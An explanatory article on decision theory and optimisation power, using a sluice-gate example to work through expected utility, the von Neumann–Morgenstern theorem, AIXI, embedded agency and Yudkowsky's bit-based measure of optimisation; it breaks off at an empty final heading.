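# Optimisation power and the utility function: how a model of actions and outcomes becomes an agent that steers the future

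## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In decision theory, the study of how beliefs and wants bear on choice, an agent is anything that chooses among actions. Suppose an agent can predict the outcome of each of its actions and has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The agent can then compare its actions by their expected outcomes and take the best one. The claim is that choosing this way steers the future, meaning that outcomes the agent prefers happen more often than they would have if something else, or nothing, had made the choice.

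The predictions and the utility function are separate parts of the agent, and changing either changes what happens. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a perfectly friendly goal, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

The decision-theoretic half of the claim is older. Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 how a person's preferences could yield numbers for both beliefs and desires. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about utility in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to choices where the probabilities are not given. The talk of steering is more recent. In 2008 the AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Optimization*, proposed describing a mind, or anything that works like one, by how far it pushes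 the world into states that it ranks highly. The post also gives a way to measure this in bits, which he explained at more length in a second post, *Measuring Optimization Power*.

### A field, a sluice gate and three neighbours

For example, an agent might control a sluice gate between a river and a field. Its possible *actions* are to leave the gate shut, half open or fully open. The possible *outcomes* are that the field is dry, watered or flooded by evening. The description of an outcome includes everything that affects the agent's ranking of how things turn out. It leaves out the colour of the evening sky unless the agent cares about that.

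The *world model* is the agent's account of how likely each outcome is, given each action:

| Gate | Dry | Watered | Flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Half open | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fully open | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Three neighbours want different things from the field. The farmer has crops in it, the brick-dryer wants to lay out bricks in the sun, and the duck-keeper wants a pond. Their *utility functions* are:

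| Neighbour | Dry | Watered | Flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Brick-dryer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck-keeper | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If none of them gets to the gate, its three positions are equally likely. Averaging each column of the world model then gives the *default distribution*, which is the probability of each outcome without an optimiser. These probabilities are 0.30 for dry, 0.37 for watered and 0.33 for flooded.

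In this example, the farmer acts only once. If the farmer could read a gauge in the morning and move the gate again at noon, they would need a *policy*, which is a rule that gives the next action after each possible history of observations and actions. An outcome would then be a whole course of events. Levine's world model for this general case has two parts. One describes which hidden states of the world produce which observations, and the other describes how actions move the world from state to state. Together, the world model and the policy determine the probability of every complete course of events.

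The probabilities in the first table can be interpreted in two ways, and the mathematics works with either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances, while Ramsey, Savage and Richard Jeffrey took them to be the agent's own degrees of belief. Decision theorists also disagree about what "given this action" means. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, so an action counts partly as a sign of how things stand. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about. The two theories use different probabilities when a choice is evidence for something it does not cause, and the gate example assumes that the probabilities are the same.

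### Why a ranking cannot decide between gambles

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. The farmer's ordering, from worst to best, is flooded, dry, watered. If each gate setting led to one certain outcome, the farmer would need only this ordering.

When results are uncertain, a ranking of them is still enough to make some choices. The brick-dryer only distinguishes a dry field from any other, so he can choose the setting with the highest chance of a dry field without putting numbers on the results. The same is true of the duck-keeper and floods. Even the farmer can rule out the fully open gate, since the half-open gate has both a lower chance of a flood and a higher chance of a watered field. But the ranking can't decide between shut and half open. Opening the gate halfway raises the chance of a watered field from 0.2 to 0.7, but also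 raises the chance of a flood from 0 to 0.2. Whether that is better depends on how bad a flood is compared with a dry field, which the ranking doesn't specify.

*Expected utility* is the standard way of making the trade. It is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, u(x)$$

where $a$ is an action, $x$ runs over the outcomes, $P(x \mid a)$ comes from the world model and $u$ is the utility function. With the farmer's numbers the half-open gate beats the shut one by 5 to 2. Now change the utility of a flood from −10 to −30. The ranking of the three outcomes is exactly what it was, yet the shut gate wins by 2 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* draws the general lesson: it makes no sense to compare averages of numbers that encode only an order, because a permissible change in the numbers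 can reverse the comparison.

Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, inferred the size of the gaps between utilities from preferences between gambles. The farmer can take a dry field for certain or a gamble between a watered field and a flooded one, and we vary the odds until the farmer is indifferent. If that happens at even odds, dry lies halfway between flooded and watered, as in the utilities −10, 0 and 10. The farmer with −30 for a flood would be indifferent only at a three-in-four chance of a watered field, since 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × −30 = 0, the utility of the dry field.

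### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This procedure presupposes that the farmer judges gambles by their expected utility, which is a substantial assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from conditions on preferences alone. Take a finite set of outcomes. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over them, so each row of the gate table is a lottery. The agent has preferences over all such lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and the theorem puts four conditions on them:

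- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. There are no cycles.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Without this there might be no odds at which the farmer is indifferent in the procedure above.
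- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. Say the farmer prefers half open to shut, and then learns that a coin toss will decide whether the landowner floods the field regardless. The farmer should still prefer half open for the case where the landowner stays away.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

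$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ \ge\ \sum_x M(x)\,u(x),$$

where $L \succeq M$ means that the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$. The function is unique up to replacing $u$ by $au + b$, with $a$ greater than 0.

If the farmer's numbers are divided by 20 and increased by a half, they become 0.5 for dry, 1 for watered and 0 for flooded. The new numbers lead to the same choice in every gamble, so they are the same utilities in different units, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different units for the same temperatures. The ratios between differences stay the same when the units change. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post comparing several ways to quantify optimisation, treats a measure as suspect if rescaling the utilities changes its value. The zero point is also arbitrary, and the farmer's 10 is not comparable with the duck-keeper's 10, so adding up the columns of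 the utility table would not show which state of the field is best for the three neighbours together.

The theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences. It requires only that the agent's preferences look *as if* it were maximising expected utility, not that the agent contain a utility function or do any arithmetic. Whether anyone is obliged to have such preferences is a separate dispute. The claim about steering, by contrast, assumes that a utility function is a working part of the agent and is about what the agent will then do.

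Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, but Savage did not. In his theory, *states* are features of the world that the agent cannot control, and an act is a function from states to outcomes. For the gate, the states could be four river levels, from lowest to highest, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. "Half open" is then an act that leaves the field dry at the lowest level, waters it at the middle two and floods it at the highest. The other two rows of the table also follow if the shut gate waters the field only at the highest level and the fully open gate floods it at the top two. Savage proved that preferences over acts, if they satisfy his axioms, determine a unique probability function along with a utility function, so both what an agent believes and what it wants can be recovered from what it prefers. The theory requires the agent to have preferences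 over every assignment of outcomes to states, including ones that nobody could carry out, such as a field that floods at every river level with the gate shut.

### Optimisation without an agent

In Yudkowsky's posts, *optimisation* is a process that moves the state of the world up a preference ordering. The definition doesn't specify how the process does this, and it covers more than agents. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which has something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, so whatever produced the car reached a very small subset of them.

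Natural selection counts as optimisation. Non-random selection among chance mutations was enough to produce a rabbit over a few billion years, without anything predicting what a mutation would lead to. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is similar. It repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whichever direction lowers the error at the current point. Optimisation does require an ordering, though. One gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and Yudkowsky does not count a population going round such a cycle as optimising anything.

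A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that an agent has a utility function and natural selection does not. For example, an agent might rank five states A to E, from worst to best, and have to choose between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. An agent that foresees both gambles needs to know how much better E is than D to choose between them. Natural selection involves no foresight and so no such choice; variants appear and some of them die out.

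Other commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a system can output an action without deciding which gamble is better, for instance by sampling at random. Another noted that a published definition of an agent as something "moved by reasons" would arguably include gradient descent. A third objected that having a utility function is trivial, since some function fits the behaviour of anything, even a table. This third point is a serious objection to using the utility function alone as the boundary.

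Prediction is a better place to draw the boundary. The farmer uses a model to predict what each gate setting would do before touching the gate, and natural selection has no such model.

### Bits and entropy

*Optimisation power* measures how much an optimiser has steered the outcome, based on how unlikely a result at least as good would have been without it. It is usually measured in bits, a unit from the theory of communication. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits because together they have 2<sup>N</sup> possible states.

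The same logarithm turns probabilities into bits, which measure how surprising an event is. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin landing heads has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 and carry 3 bits, because bits add when the probabilities of independent events multiply. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million and carry 20 bits.

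*Entropy* is the average surprise over everything that might happen:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has less, about 0.88 bits, since heads is only mildly surprising and the more surprising tails comes up less often. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

The default distribution for the field has an entropy of 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three outcomes. Leaving the gate shut and opening it fully both reduce this to 0.72 bits, because each action's row in the table consists of a 0.8, a 0.2 and a zero. The brick-dryer gets a dry field four times out of five with the gate shut and never with it fully open. Entropy measures how predictable the evening's outcome is, but judging whether that outcome is good requires a preference ordering.

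## How predictions and a utility function select an action

To choose a setting for the sluice gate, the farmer first lists the settings and uses the world model to find how likely each outcome is under each one. The farmer then works out the expected utility of each setting and takes the setting with the highest. For the half-open gate, the expected utility is 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 5. The full results for the three neighbours are:

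| Gate | Farmer | Brick-dryer | Duck-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Half open | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Fully open | −6 | 0 | 8 |

The neighbours agree about what the gate does, but each would set it differently. The farmer opens it halfway, the brick-dryer leaves it shut and the duck-keeper opens it fully. By default, each state of the field has roughly a one-in-three chance. The farmer raises the chance of a watered field to 0.7, and the other two each raise the chance of the outcome they want to 0.8.

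In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky writes this procedure as a short program that assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and treats the two as different types. He uses this distinction to answer a philosopher who claims that people only ever care about their own happiness. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. But any agent that follows the procedure takes the action with the highest expected utility, so the reply doesn't identify what she wanted. The future she steers towards depends on the utilities she assigns to outcomes, including her son being alive.

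Maximising expected utility can favour a small chance of a large benefit over a smaller but certain one. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a page from an introduction to utilitarianism, compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If every life adds the same utility, the gamble has ten times the expected utility of the certain rescue. An agent that maximises expected utility would prefer the certain rescue only if saving a thousand people had less than a hundred times the utility of saving one.

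### Choosing over many steps

Levine extends the calculation to an agent that acts $N$ times. At step $t$ the world is in a state $z_t$ that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, which depends on that state, and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state. The history $h_t$ contains everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the complete record, including the hidden states. The probability of a trajectory under a policy $\pi$ is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

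$$Q_\pi(\tau) = p(z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{N} T(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

The world model supplies $p$, which covers the starting state and the observations, and $T$, which covers the effects of actions. The agent controls only $\pi$, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$$

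This is the same as the gate calculation, except that policies replace settings and trajectories replace evenings. The utility function $u$ doesn't appear in $p$ or $T$. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes the same separation by removing the reward from a standard decision problem and adding a utility function afterwards.

Since the states are hidden, the agent must track how likely each one is. Levine's agent does this by predicting how the state has changed since the last step and then correcting the prediction with the new observation. Suppose last night the farmer gave the river a 0.2 chance of being at its highest level, and then it rained. According to the farmer's model, rain brings a lower river up to the highest level with probability 0.25, and a river already there stays there with probability 0.5. The predicted chance is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. In the morning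 a gauge reads "high". The gauge gives that reading nine times in ten when the river is at its highest level and one time in ten otherwise, so by Bayes's rule the updated chance is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

At the highest level, a half-open gate floods the field and a shut gate waters it. Before the reading, the half-open gate was slightly better, at 3.1 to 3, if the three lower levels keep their relative odds. After the reading, the shut gate is better, at 7.9 to −6.1. The best action depends on what the gauge will read, so the agent needs a policy and not just a list of actions.

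### Steps that nobody values

In a variation on the original table, the gate is locked shut and the landowner has the key. The farmer can spend the morning fetching the key or stay at home, and can set the gate at noon only with the key. It is easiest to solve this by starting from noon. With the key, the farmer's best action is to open the gate halfway, for an expected utility of 5, while without it the gate stays shut, for an expected utility of 2. So the farmer fetches the key, even though the farmer's utility function has entries only for dry, watered and flooded fields.

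The key becomes an *instrumental goal*, something the agent pursues because it helps to reach something else it values. The key is worth even more to the duck-keeper, who gets 8 with it and 0 without it. The brick-dryer has no use for the key, because the gate is already where he wants it.

Yudkowsky says that instrumental value comes from the agent's world model. If the farmer learns that the landowner has changed the lock, the key becomes worthless, even though the farmer's utility function hasn't changed. He also describes instrumental goals as a planning shortcut. If an intermediate state usually leads to the desired outcome, the agent can plan how to reach that state without working out everything that follows. The shortcut can fail because some ways of reaching the state don't lead to the outcome. You need to get into your car to drive to the shop, but you wouldn't rip the door off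 with a steam shovel to get in, because you couldn't then drive the car.

### AIXI

The farmer starts with a world model. AIXI, a mathematical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts without one and considers every computable world at once. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its simplest version in one line. In each cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, up to a final cycle $m$:

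$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a possible world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum runs over the programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The bracket adds up the remaining rewards, which play the role of utility. The alternating sums and maxima work back to the present as the farmer did with the key, averaging over what the world might do and taking the best action at each step.

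The weights come from the *Solomonoff prior*, which Ray Solomonoff developed for predicting sequences. If coin flips determine the bits of the universal computer's program, a particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a program that is ten bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight. AIXI learns by discarding every program whose output contradicts what it has seen. The weights depend on the choice of universal computer, but *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) notes that the resulting priors differ only by a constant factor. This is because any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a suitable prefix.

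Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, based partly on the result that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. He admits that some of the known optimality results are weaker than one would like.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, meaning a program could output guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually stop changing, but there would be no general way to tell when they had stopped. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that AIXI may be harder to compute than this unless the agent can settle for an action slightly worse than the best. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the theory as a reference point in *From AGI to ASI*, where they take universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

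### The cost of looking ahead

Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, even with a known world model. Ten actions at each of 20 steps make 10<sup>20</sup> plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would take about 3,000 years. There are far more policies than plans, because a policy needs an action for every observation history, and there are about 2.1 million histories if one of two observations arrives at each step. Working backwards avoids listing the policies, but the tree of possible futures still has 20<sup>20</sup> branches (about 10<sup>26</sup>). Levine makes a similar objection to the utility-maximising picture of agents, and adds that exact belief updating also takes a lot of computation, since it involves a sum over every hidden state.

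Real planners skip most of the tree. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who notices that a plan begins with shooting their own foot rejects every other plan that begins the same way. With ten possible first actions, this removes 10<sup>19</sup> plans at once. Chess programs usually can't follow a game to its end, so they look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting position is. The estimate can come from a formula that scores the board, from quick simulated games, or from what the program learned in earlier games.

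The farmer could use an estimate in the same way. If having the key at noon has usually been worth 5, the farmer can decide to fetch it without thinking about the gate settings. But the estimate may be out of date, in which case the farmer will fetch a key that no longer fits the lock.

Hutter reports early results on small games from MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI. The agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules. It replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a prediction method from data compression, and the full tree with a form of tree search that had been successful in computer Go.

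### Selection and control

The farmer can compare the rows of the table without moving any water. The settings can be considered in any order, and considering one doesn't affect the others. Moving the gate is different because there is only one evening, and the farmer sees the result of only one setting. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, distinguishes these two activities in *Selection vs Control*. He argues that "optimisation" covers both and that people make mistakes by confusing them.

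A *selection* process can try any of its options, get a score for each and try again. Only its final output matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries candidate solutions one after another and finds better ones as it goes. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every correction affects which corrections are possible later. We can judge how well a selection process has done by comparing its output with a randomly chosen option. To judge a controller, we have to decide what would have happened without it, and there may be several reasonable answers.

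A controller doesn't have to carry out the expected-utility calculation. A thermostat responds to the temperature without comparing plans. A guided missile could even track its target with a simple world model and still get its next turn from a formula. A chess program both controls and searches, since every move counts in the real game and it chooses each one by searching through possible moves. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build powerful controllers.

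Such an agent can be a good selector but a bad controller. Suppose silt has blocked the channel, so that a half-open gate now leaves the field dry. A farmer who doesn't know this will still correctly find the best setting according to the table, but the field will be dry.

The distinction is imprecise, and Demski says he remains somewhat confused about it. A gambler choosing between slot machines has the same options every time, which resembles selection, but each attempt costs money, which makes it control. He suggests the terms might describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. The 2026 post *On Goal-Models* uses the distinction to argue against describing all goals with utility functions. For example, a painter might keep moving a picture closer to an ideal without being able to compare an X% chance of one painting with a Y% chance of another. The post says a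 student who hopes to run a large company is too far from the goal to work this way and has to select between plans. A commenter replied that choosing a career is also control, since the student gets only one.

### Assuming success and predicting the action

Another way to get an action from a predictive model is to assume that things turned out well and ask which action was probably taken. A comment under *On Goal-Models* describes *decision transformers*, which do this after learning to predict recorded behaviour, such as play in Atari games. The user specifies a result, such as the player winning, and the model samples an action from those it predicts for a game with that result. The commenter says that this takes little computation and does "a decent job" without a utility function.

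Conditioning on an outcome differs from maximising expected utility. Suppose the farmer's predictor starts with equal odds on the three settings, and the farmer conditions it on the field being watered. The chances of a watered field are 0.2 with the gate shut, 0.7 with it half open and 0.2 with it fully open. By Bayes's rule, the predictor then picks the half-open gate with probability 0.7 / 1.1, or about 64%, and each of the other two with probability about 18%. The farmer's expected utility is about 2.45, which is much better than the 0.33 from a random setting but only about half of the 5 from maximising.

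The starting odds strongly affect which action the predictor picks. Suppose it learned from a gatekeeper who left the gate shut nine days in ten and split the remaining days equally between the other settings. Conditioned on a watered field, it leaves the gate shut 80% of the time. Always taking its most probable action wouldn't help, because the gate would then stay shut every time. As the commenter points out, a decision transformer doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the result it was conditioned on.

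Conditioning on "watered" also ignores how bad the other outcomes are. If the farmer's utility for a flood falls from −10 to −30, a maximiser switches to the shut gate, which has an expected utility of 2. The predictor that started with equal odds still opens the gate halfway 64% of the time and fully 18% of the time, and its average utility falls to −3.

The commenter also warns about cause and effect. A gatekeeper who can see the river might open the gate fully when the water is low, open it halfway at the second-highest level and close it at the highest. The gatekeeper's records would then show the field watered every day, whatever the setting. A predictor that learns from these records but can't see the river will predict that all three settings always water the field. It will use each setting as often as the gatekeeper did, and the field will be watered only half the time.

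In a task with several steps, the value of an action also depends on what the agent expects itself to do later. If the farmer assumes that they will set the gate at random once they have the key, having the key is worth only 0.33, and staying at home is better. According to the commenter, the general fix is to search through the possible trajectories, which brings back the computation that conditioning had avoided.

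A goal can be written as a probability distribution without causing these problems. Levine describes *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which the agent has a distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive, and prefers policies that make its future observations unsurprising according to $g$. In his example, a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Choosing policies this way is expected-utility maximisation with $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$. Active inference adds a bonus for observations that are informative about the hidden state. A utility maximiser has no such bonus and seeks information only when it predicts, while planning, that the information will be useful. Levine sees the bonus as a substitute for that planning that needs less computation.

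### Agents inside the world they model

All of these calculations treat the outcome as a function of the action, as if the agent acted on the world from outside. Demski and Scott Garrabrant question this in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and doesn't need to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her model has to include her own choice.

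This causes trouble even in a simple problem where an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows its own source code well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. Calculating the probability of an outcome given that it takes the five then requires dividing by zero, so the agent can't calculate what the five would have been worth.

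An agent that reasons by proof can do worse and take the five. Suppose it looks for a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If such a proof exists, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the five. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the five.

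One response is to make the agent try unlikely actions occasionally, so that it learns what they lead to. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where this teaches the wrong lesson. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A guard who steals once at random might profit, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted the theft, but a person who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

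The sluice gate example avoids these difficulties because the river doesn't respond to the farmer's reasoning. The difficulties arise when something in the world depends on the agent's reasoning, such as an accurate predictor or a copy of the agent, or when the agent knows too much about its own choice. People manage to take the ten dollars, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something the formal theory doesn't yet capture.

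Emmy is also smaller than the world that contains her, so she can't store even one complete description of it. Bayesian learning usually assumes *realizability*, which means that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Without it, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and its probabilities may not match how often things happen. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions also assume realizability. AIXI's hypotheses are roughly the worlds that a computer could simulate. AIXI itself is not computable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI.

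Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as products of the same rules as everything else it observes. They considered an environment with no observations, in which each action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the variant assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero, so it fails to learn even this rule. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one lets it learn any deterministic computable environment. The failure may never occur in practice, because the proof uses actions chosen to produce it, and the agent might not choose them.

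Wyeth and Hutter prefer another variant, reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a reflective oracle, which puts the agent in the same class as the worlds it considers and lets it learn about worlds that contain agents like itself. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, which Emmy doesn't have.

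## Measuring optimisation power from a preference ordering

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure needs only a result and a ranking of the possible outcomes. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the result, so it rises by one bit each time that fraction halves. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which an optimiser gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least this good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the result scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

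Counting has a drawback, which is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The sluice gate example has three outcomes, so a watered field, the farmer's favourite, is worth about 1.58 bits. If we split "flooded" into ankle-deep and knee-deep, there are four outcomes and the same watered field is worth 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with the default distribution $p$:

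$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \,\succeq\, x} p(y)$$

The sum includes every outcome $y$ at least as good as $x$, so it is the default probability of doing at least as well as the optimiser did. Dividing the floods into more specific outcomes no longer changes the result, because their probabilities still add up to 0.33.

As *Order-theoretic optimization* explains, a preference ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up the ordering, but comparing how strongly two systems do so typically requires a probability measure or a utility function.

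### Scoring the gate settings

If each gate position is equally likely by default, the farmer's outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Default probability | Default probability of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watered | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.45 |
| Dry | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Flooded | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The optimisation power of an action is the average of these bits, weighted by the probabilities that the action gives to the outcomes. For the half-open gate, this is 0.7 × 1.45 + 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0, or about 1.07 bits. The shut gate scores 0.76 and the fully open gate scores 0.29. A setting chosen at random averages 0.71 bits, so a score above zero doesn't by itself show skill. The shut gate is barely better than random, and the fully open gate is much worse.

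We can also use bits to compare agents that want different things. With their best settings, the brick-dryer scores 1.39 bits and the duck-keeper 1.27, so both steer the field more than the farmer does. We can't compare their utilities this way, because the units of utility are arbitrary. In his 2008 post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky gives this as a reason not to measure an agent's intelligence by the average utility it achieves.

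The measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If a flood is worth −30 to the farmer, the best choice is to leave the gate shut, but the half-open gate still scores 1.07 because the ordering hasn't changed. Measures that use utilities have problems of their own, and *Optimisation Measures* (2023) shows that one set of desirable properties can't all hold at once.

### Surprise as evidence

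In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky interprets the number as how surprised you would be by a result this good if you thought no optimiser was around. A highly optimised result is therefore strong evidence of an optimiser.

A stranger who sees the field watered on one evening learns little, because that outcome is only 1.9 times as likely with the farmer's half-open gate as with a random setting. Suppose the stranger watches for ten evenings and sees the field watered on seven, flooded on two and dry on one. If the evenings are independent, this record is about 11 times as likely with the farmer in charge as with random settings.

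A commenter under the post objected that Yudkowsky was repeating a mistake people make with p-values. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual result was with an optimiser compared with how likely it was without one, not on the probability of a result at least as good. If you know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter thought the measure might still work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. The objection is correct, so bits count as evidence only when combined with some expectation of what optimisers achieve.

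You also need some idea of what the optimiser wants. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and got it would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to suppose a mind with a certain goal and power only if doing so shortens your total description of what happens. Specifying a random-looking sequence as the goal takes as many bits as specifying it as the result, so supposing a mind that wanted it doesn't shorten the description. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is simpler than supposing that the coin wants to land heads.

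Goals are more useful for predicting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it is much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. Yudkowsky adds that this depends on who is predicting, because a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a mechanism, without referring to goals.

### Where the disorder goes

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system doesn't decrease. An optimiser that makes the world more orderly in one respect must therefore make it less orderly in another. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. You don't know whether it is set to 1 or 0. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of entropy from the switch, which must move elsewhere, for example into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. Nobody cares about the photon,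 so relative to your preferences the world has become more orderly.

This depends on the agent not caring about the photon. Suppose the waste heat also has two possible states, and you know which one it starts in. The switch and the heat together then have two possible combinations. Forcing the switch to 1 still leaves two, because the laws of physics don't merge distinct states into one, so the switch is now certain and the heat is uncertain. An agent that cares only about the switch has raised its chance of getting what it wants from a half to one, but for an agent that also wants the heat in its original state, the chance is still a half.

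Yudkowsky concludes that optimisation would be impossible if our preferences didn't separate what we care about from everything else. The farmer can water the field because the farmer doesn't mind where the rest of the river goes or how warm the gate's hinges get.

### Rare results and hard problems

Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under *Optimization* that the size of a target is not enough to determine how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, but without helpful structure, even a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find.

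A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks. In the first, a program must output 10 million identical bits. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the program must output 10 million bits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Far more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, yet this task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

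Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. A mind that could only try random sequences and learn whether each one passed would find the first task harder. He also denied that search spaces have any inherent difficulty beyond how hard they are for random selection. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, while a person can calculate the slope and jump ahead, so the same space is easier for the person.

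The commenter still objected that withholding all feedback except pass or fail changes the problem. With a score that showed how close each attempt was, the first task would be easier again. This seems right about difficulty, but Yudkowsky's measure is of how rare the result is. He suggests building a measure of impressiveness from optimisation power and facts about the observer. Deep Blue's programmers only had to write the program once, while the program has to find good moves in every game.

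A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts as far more bits of optimisation, although pressing either takes the same effort.

### Wealth, time and computing power

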